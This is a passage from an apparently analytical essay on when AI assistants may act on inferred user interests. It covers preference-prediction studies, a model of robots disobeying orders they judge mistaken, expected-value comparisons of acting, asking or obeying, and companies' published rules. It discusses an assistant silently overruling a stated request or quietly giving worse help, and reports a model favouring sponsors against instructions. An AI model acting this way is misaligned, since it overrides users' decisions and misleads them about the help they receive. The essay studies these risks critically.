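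Language models have had mixed results at predicting a person's choices from their other choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices between cancer treatments. It was right 70.5% of the time after seeing 28 of a patient's other choices, but only 53% of the time, close to guessing, after seeing five. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' responses, so their choices may have been more regular than real people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models saw 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney, and improved little or not at all at predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time when it had to pick a patient, so the choices contained information that the language models didn't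 use. An assistant that simply reads a user's history before answering may have the same weakness. Neither test is much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors are either unhelpful or unnecessary. If a patient wrote in her old messages what she would want, her family can read them and doesn't need a predictor. If she wrote only about football and holidays, it isn't clear why the messages should reveal her views on ventilators. A defender could reply that a model might combine hundreds of faint clues that no relative would have time to find, but only experiments can settle whether it can do so reliably.

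Those experiments are difficult because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check a prediction with the patient it is for. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. So researchers have to test predictors against people's answers about imagined situations, which may not match what those people would want in a real crisis. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

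In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported using predictors. But they wanted surrogates to keep the final say, and some feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate.

### What changes when the person can answer

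A predictor that is right 70% of the time is respectably accurate in intensive care, where the alternative is a relative who is right 68% of the time. The same accuracy is poor for an assistant, because the alternative is the user's own answer and the user can usually correct the assistant in one sentence.

To justify overriding a user, a system must be right in the cases where it disagrees with her. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for this, because most predictions of her interests will agree with what she asked for and so make no difference. None of the tests of patient preferences measured accuracy in cases of disagreement, because none compared a prediction with a stated wish that the patient might have been wrong about. The medical evidence therefore supports using inference when someone has not stated a wish, but not to override a wish they have stated.

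Even in medicine, some of the better ideas involve the person in the prediction. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's *advance directive*, the document that sets out future treatment wishes, while she can still edit it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five rounds of imagined scenarios to train an AI agent to make such decisions for them. Nine changed at least one stated preference during the process. Some changes were attempts to steer the agent, but others reflected a change of mind that a prediction based on their initial statements would have missed.

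Some users are in a position more like the patient's. Suppose the learner leaves an assistant to finish a project overnight, and it has to choose between two software libraries to continue. She is asleep, and waiting for her would waste the night. Substituted judgment is the natural standard here, so the assistant should pick the library she would probably have picked, even if it thinks another would be better for her. It can also choose the option that is easier to reverse, which doctors can rarely do, and tell her in the morning.

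### Norms for the role instead of guesses about the person

A system might not need a complete theory of its user's interests to treat her well. A pharmacist who sees a dangerous dose on a prescription will query it without knowing what the customer wants from life, because that is part of the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems likewise follow norms suited to their roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. They argue that a person's preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant, because preferences change over time and conflict between situations.

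This makes some of the earlier problems easier. A tutoring program should offer the learner a hint first, because good tutors do, and she knew that when she opened it. A coding tool should send her the code. Neither program has to infer whether she really wants to learn. People can also debate whether tutors should give hints, whereas only the learner can dispute what the system has inferred about her. The payday loan recommendations would have violated a norm against exploiting distressed customers, and no one would have needed to estimate a particular customer's welfare to see that.

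The proposal works less well where the role is vague. Pharmacy's norms developed over centuries, but people use the same chat assistant as a tutor, a secretary and a confidant. A good secretary types a letter as dictated, while a good confidant might ask whether sending it is wise. The assistant still has to infer which role the user wants it to play, or ask her, but that is a smaller inference than one about her whole life.

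It is also unclear who would negotiate the norms. AI companies have written most of the existing rules for their own assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would like many systems, each with norms agreed on by the people it affects, instead of one standard for everyone. A school could plausibly do this for its tutoring program, but it would be much harder for an assistant with a billion users.

### Who defines flourishing?

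In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should aim at human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, as well as at following norms and avoiding harm. They compare most existing work on AI safety to psychology before it began to study happiness as well as illness. A system can pass every safety test and still do little for the people who use it. They suggest that aiming at flourishing might also prevent some failures, such as flattery, that developers now deal with one at a time. They draw this suggestion from psychology, where building up people's strengths seems to reduce some psychiatric symptoms. Finding out whether the analogy holds would take experiments with AI models.

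They recognise that such a system could easily become paternalistic, especially if it relies on hidden assumptions about the good life and presents its nudges as kindness. They argue that users should choose the goals, and they distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a user authorises the system to help bring her everyday actions into line with her own higher aims, from *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else sets those aims. One person might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another might prefer one that supports her long-term development.

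Feinberg could accept guidance that the user has agreed to, and perhaps Berlin could too, because the agreement comes from the actual user and not from an imagined truer self. For the learner, such guidance might be a setting that makes the assistant offer hints before code. Like Alice's instruction about food, this setting replaces an inferred interest with a stated one.

But consent to a general aim leaves a lot for the system to decide. A user who turns on "support my long-term development" hasn't said whether she should study tonight or see her friends, so the assistant will decide according to someone's idea of development. If the company wrote that idea, she has consented to guidance whose content she may never have seen. Many users will never choose a setting and will simply get the default, as Sunstein and Thaler would expect. Laukkonen and colleagues propose spreading the power to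 define flourishing among many communities and overseers, so that no single institution controls it. That would give people a real choice between conceptions of a good life, provided they could switch systems easily. But a person whose community has a narrow idea of how she should live might get an assistant that follows it.

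## How can a system use inferred interests without overruling the user?

An assistant that ignored every inference and did exactly what its user typed could not be accused of paternalism, but it would also carry out her mistakes. If the programming learner told it to delete her new draft when she meant the old one, it would delete the new one without comment. Inferences can help an assistant catch such mistakes, and it can often use them without deciding anything on the user's behalf.

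### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a series of orders to a robot, meaning any system that acts on its own. The robot's reward is whatever benefits her, but it doesn't know at first how much she values each feature of an outcome, such as speed or cost. Her orders follow the noisy-choice rule, so she sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her values from her orders, and can then obey the latest one or do something else.

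Suppose a user repeatedly tells a robot which of two options to pick. The better option is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and she names the better one 90% of the time. A robot that always obeys gets her an average of 0.9 per order. A robot that has learned what she values can get her 1 every time by disobeying the 10% of her orders that are mistaken.

The paper proves a general version of this. If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy does at least as well on average as always obeying her, and it does better unless she never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, but it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable.

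This result makes sense because a robot that may disobey can still obey. If its beliefs are correct, having another option can't make its best choice worse. A lot therefore depends on the model being correct, and Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

Leaving out something the person cares about is an especially harmful error. Suppose a coding assistant judges programs only by speed and brevity, and the learner can have one of three versions:

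| Version | Speed | Brevity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The user orders program B because it is the only one she can read. The assistant's model considers only speed and brevity, and no weights on those two make B the clear favourite. Under that model, she should want A if she likes fast, short programs and C if she dislikes them. The assistant therefore treats her order as a mistake and sends one of the others. If its model included readability, her order would make sense and the assistant could obey it.

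In the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. Robots with these features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed, and they eventually learned to ignore the extra features. So it is safer for a designer to include too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

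Another simulation tested a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out which values best explain each one on its own. The order should nearly always be the best action under those values, since they only have to fit that order. If it often isn't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

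The learner's order for B would fail the check, but the check can detect a mistake only if the mistake makes her orders hard to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an assistant that mistook her tiredness for a preference could still explain every request for finished code perfectly. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until then.

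### Acting, asking or doing as told

The learner's stated wish is to learn. The earlier calculation nevertheless put the probability that she wants finished work at 84%, or at 53% if the designer allowed for her deadlines. Suppose her assistant could drop the explanations and just send code. Compared with following her stated wish, this gains her 1 if the inference is right, because it saves her time. It loses her 5 if the inference is wrong, because she misses practice she wanted and may not notice for months. If the inference is right with probability p, then

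expected gain from acting = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5

Asking her first costs 0.1 for the interruption. If she answers reliably, the assistant drops the explanations only when she wants it to:

expected gain from asking = p × 1 − 0.1

| | 84% confidence | 53% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her stated wish | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the inference | 0.04 | −1.82 |
| Ask first | 0.74 | 0.43 |

At 84%, acting on the inference is barely better than doing as she said, and at 53% it is much worse. Asking is the best choice in both cases. Acting without asking would be better only if the assistant were more than 98% confident, when the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the burden of the question.

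Asking would still be worthwhile if she gave the wrong answer a tenth of the time, yielding 0.58 at 84% confidence and 0.14 at 53%. But the assistant shouldn't ask before every request, because fifty questions would reduce the total value by 5, as much as acting on a wrong inference would. It should ask once and keep the answer until something changes.

The stakes in this example are invented, and the confidence is uncertain too. If a designer started out thinking it equally likely that learners ask for finished code 40% or 70% of the time, they would put the probability at about 65%, and acting would have an expected loss of about 1.1.

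The calculation also leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. She may want to make this choice herself even if the assistant would have made the same one. If being overruled made her worse off by 0.2 for that reason, whether or not the inference was right, acting on the inference at 84% confidence would be worth −0.16. An assistant that couldn't ask should then do what she said. The calculation also ignores what she might learn from her own mistakes, and the chance that months of finished code would change what she wants. It omits the operator too, which may find one kind of help cheaper to provide.

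### Choosing what to ask

An assistant can ask too many questions or too few. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid needless clarifying questions in simple tasks, while the models in the *PrefDisco* tests usually asked too few questions to learn what their users wanted.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues) offers a way to choose which questions to ask a user when the system knows something the user doesn't. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to the art museum. He doesn't know about the metro, so he expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which he wants to see. He mentions neither because he thinks every route includes them. A system that sent him by metro would get him to the museum but miss part of what he wanted.

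The method considers the different ideas that the user might have of the city. For each one, it finds the places he would think he couldn't avoid, and treats them as possible unstated wishes. It then looks for a route that includes them all. If there is one, the system takes it and asks nothing. If roadworks make the river crossing impossible, it asks whether he needs to cross the river. When it has to choose among several questions that each cost the same, it picks the one with the lowest

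expected number of questions = 1 + P(yes) × number left after a yes + P(no) × number left after a no

Suppose the possible wishes are the river, the centre and a market, and only the river is out of reach. The system only has to ask whether the user needs the river. If he doesn't, it can include the other two places without asking about them. If he does, no route will satisfy him, and the system can tell him so. The researchers prove that asking about the unreachable places first always minimises the expected number of questions.

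Here the system uses its inference to add things the user would probably have mentioned, and it asks him when it can't provide them. The proof assumes that he always answers correctly, which is reasonable for a river crossing. But the learner may not know how much of her code she wants to write herself, and a well-chosen question won't settle that.

### Feeds that take requests

People can also give instructions to a feed, which normally relies on what they click. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, added requests in ordinary language to the kind of weighted score that recommender systems already use:

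score = engagement score + w × fit with the request

Suppose a user asks for thoughtful history videos. A history documentary scores 0.3 for engagement and 0.9 for fit with her request, while a gossip clip scores 0.7 for engagement and 0.1 for fit. Each video's total is its engagement score plus w times its fit score. If w is 0.25, the gossip clip still ranks higher, by 0.725 to 0.525. If w is 1, the documentary ranks higher, by 1.2 to 0.8. An operator could therefore accept requests but give them too little weight to matter, although the researchers note that the operator could also let users set w themselves.

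How well an item fits a request is also inferred. A language model estimates how well films match various requests, and a faster model is trained to imitate 220,000 of these estimates. The faster model processes each new request once instead of judging every item separately, so requests can affect which items a site considers in the first place, even if the site has billions.

Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes looking for films with this system and eight with only the usual filters for genre and decade.

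| | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Recommended films they had already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films they marked as interesting | 16% | 14% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last, engagement. With 19 participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that engagement would stay the same on a real site. The participants were also film enthusiasts who had come to try a new tool, whereas research cited by Carroll and colleagues found that people rarely use the controls platforms already offer. Similarly, in the *Compass* study of YouTube Shorts, people refined their preferences far more often when the system prompted them.

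Participants didn't want the system to stop guessing altogether. One wrote a detailed request, then decided to make it vaguer because "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

### Showing people what the system has inferred

A user can't correct an inference she doesn't know about. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, makes inferences like those the General User Model makes from screenshots, and shows the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. The participants chose about half of these, and the tool chose the rest, which it had rated the most sensitive.

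People judged 77% of the inferences accurate and rated their comfort with the inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average. But 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged only 1.7 for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. In those cases, people often objected less to what the system had inferred than to how it could have done so.

Many of the tool's mistakes came from treating what someone was working on as a fact about them. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Another had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail in it to be about them. A third wanted to be able to tell the tool that she had asked about something only once.

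Participants didn't welcome every accurate inference. They considered 166 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

Who would use the inference, and for what, made a large difference:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
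| Advertisers choose relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools personalise actions they take for the user | 2.34 |

Participants said they had chosen to use the platform and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with the other recipients. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their health problems or other weaknesses. The survey paired each recipient with one use, so it can't show whether the recipient or the use bothered people more. Still, the results suggest that accepting personalised answers doesn't amount to agreeing to personalised ads.

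Monteiro and colleagues propose that users could accept or reject an inference when the system makes it. Later, they could correct it, limit its use or let it expire, and they could approve each use by an outside company. In the *behavior latticing* study, the system described one participant's spring-break habits as her character, and an expiry date would have suited her case. Reviewing every inference would take a lot of effort, though, and the researchers leave open how much to ask of users.

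The study had few participants, who tended to be young and familiar with AI, and it didn't test whether correcting inferences leads to better help. Users can also be wrong about themselves, but nearly all the people who analysed their chat logs accepted the results once they saw them, which is a good reason to show the evidence next to each inference. If the learner still rejects the statement that she relies on finished code, the system could keep a count of her requests without treating it as a description of what she wants.

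### Advice and permission

Even if a system has a user's values right, she may not want it to act for her. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed each person how three AI advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone must choose between her friend Maya's birthday party and preparing a work presentation. A participant who valued caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

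| Adviser | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and her reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya you care |
| Shares only her decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation |
| Shares only her reasons | Stay home and prepare | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself |

When people chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like an alternative view that starts from what they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's decision from questionnaire scores rather than asking the participant to choose. Some participants may have preferred the adviser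 that shared only their reasons because the researchers had inferred their decision incorrectly.

That preference disappeared when people considered using the advisers for new tasks, and no adviser was consistently the favourite. People were also less willing to use any of the advisers as the AI's role grew. They refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38% about who could act for them. The choices about consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job applicants, so different tasks can't explain the gap between 12% and 38%. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27% figure is harder to compare.

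The tasks were imagined, and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle them, so some may have refused out of caution. Participants were still willing to let an adviser act in 62% of choices. A system that never acted would disappoint them, but one that acted whenever they liked its advice would often do so without their permission.

### What the companies' rules say

Companies that train assistants have to turn all this into instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (published in January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (revised in August 2026) both cover users' well-being, users' right to decide, and the authority of operators, whom OpenAI calls developers.

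| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant |
| Autonomy | Voice concerns, then respect the user's choice in matters within her own life | Obey instructions outside certain categories, and act only within an agreed scope |
| Operators | Respect reasonable product decisions without asking for reasons | Put the developer's instructions above the user's, but below OpenAI's fixed rules |

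Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about a user's flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They accept reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". If Claude can reasonably infer that someone's dependence isn't in her interest, it may also take that into account, even if she hasn't said so.

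The constitution limits what Claude may do with such an inference. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude considers wrong, Claude can object but should try to fix it the way the user asked. If it decides to help with only part of a task, it must make that clear, and it must not give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. An assistant would probably break that rule if it quietly sent the learner hints when she had asked for finished code, but it could send the code and remind her of her goal without breaking it.

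OpenAI relies more on who gave the instruction. It says that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It wants the model to follow a chain of command instead, even when some people might disagree with the result. Under the October 2025 text, the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that requires it to refuse or give a safer answer.

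OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are the parts of the Model Spec that no one can override in a conversation. Since October 2025, these rules have included a section on supporting people's ties to the rest of the world, which discourages behaviour that could make a user isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. So OpenAI doesn't always defer to stated wishes either. If a lonely user asked for a companion that would help her avoid other people, the model should presumably decline, even if the app's developer wanted it to agree.

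OpenAI requires assistants that carry out tasks to have the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The assistant should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions. This fits the evidence that people distinguish taking advice from handing over a task, but if agreement can be implicit, the assistant could infer the user's permission as well as their interests.

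The documents also matter when the operator and the user disagree. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, gives the example of a developer who sets up a maths tutor to give hints, not solutions. If the student asks for the answer, the developer's instruction takes precedence. That seems fair in a tutoring program, but a flight site could use the same authority to promote its sponsors. The order of authority is the same in both cases, so other rules have to protect the user.

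Askell and Carlsmith say operators have a right to make "reasonable product decisions". The word "reasonable" seems to exclude some instructions, so the model has to judge which ones are reasonable.

Models may not follow the rules published for them, and Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has built a set of tests to measure how well models follow its Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Such tests can reveal where a model departs from the rules, but not whether the rules are good for users.

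In the flight-booking experiments, GPT-5.1 often favoured sponsors even when told to act only for the customer. This is a partial outside check, but it doesn't measure compliance with OpenAI's current rules because the model is older than they are.

A tester could check for silent overruling more directly by giving an assistant two versions of a user's history that differ only in whether they suggest the user wants to learn. She would then ask for the same finished code with each version. If the assistant withholds the code in only one case and doesn't explain why, it is putting its inference in place of the request.
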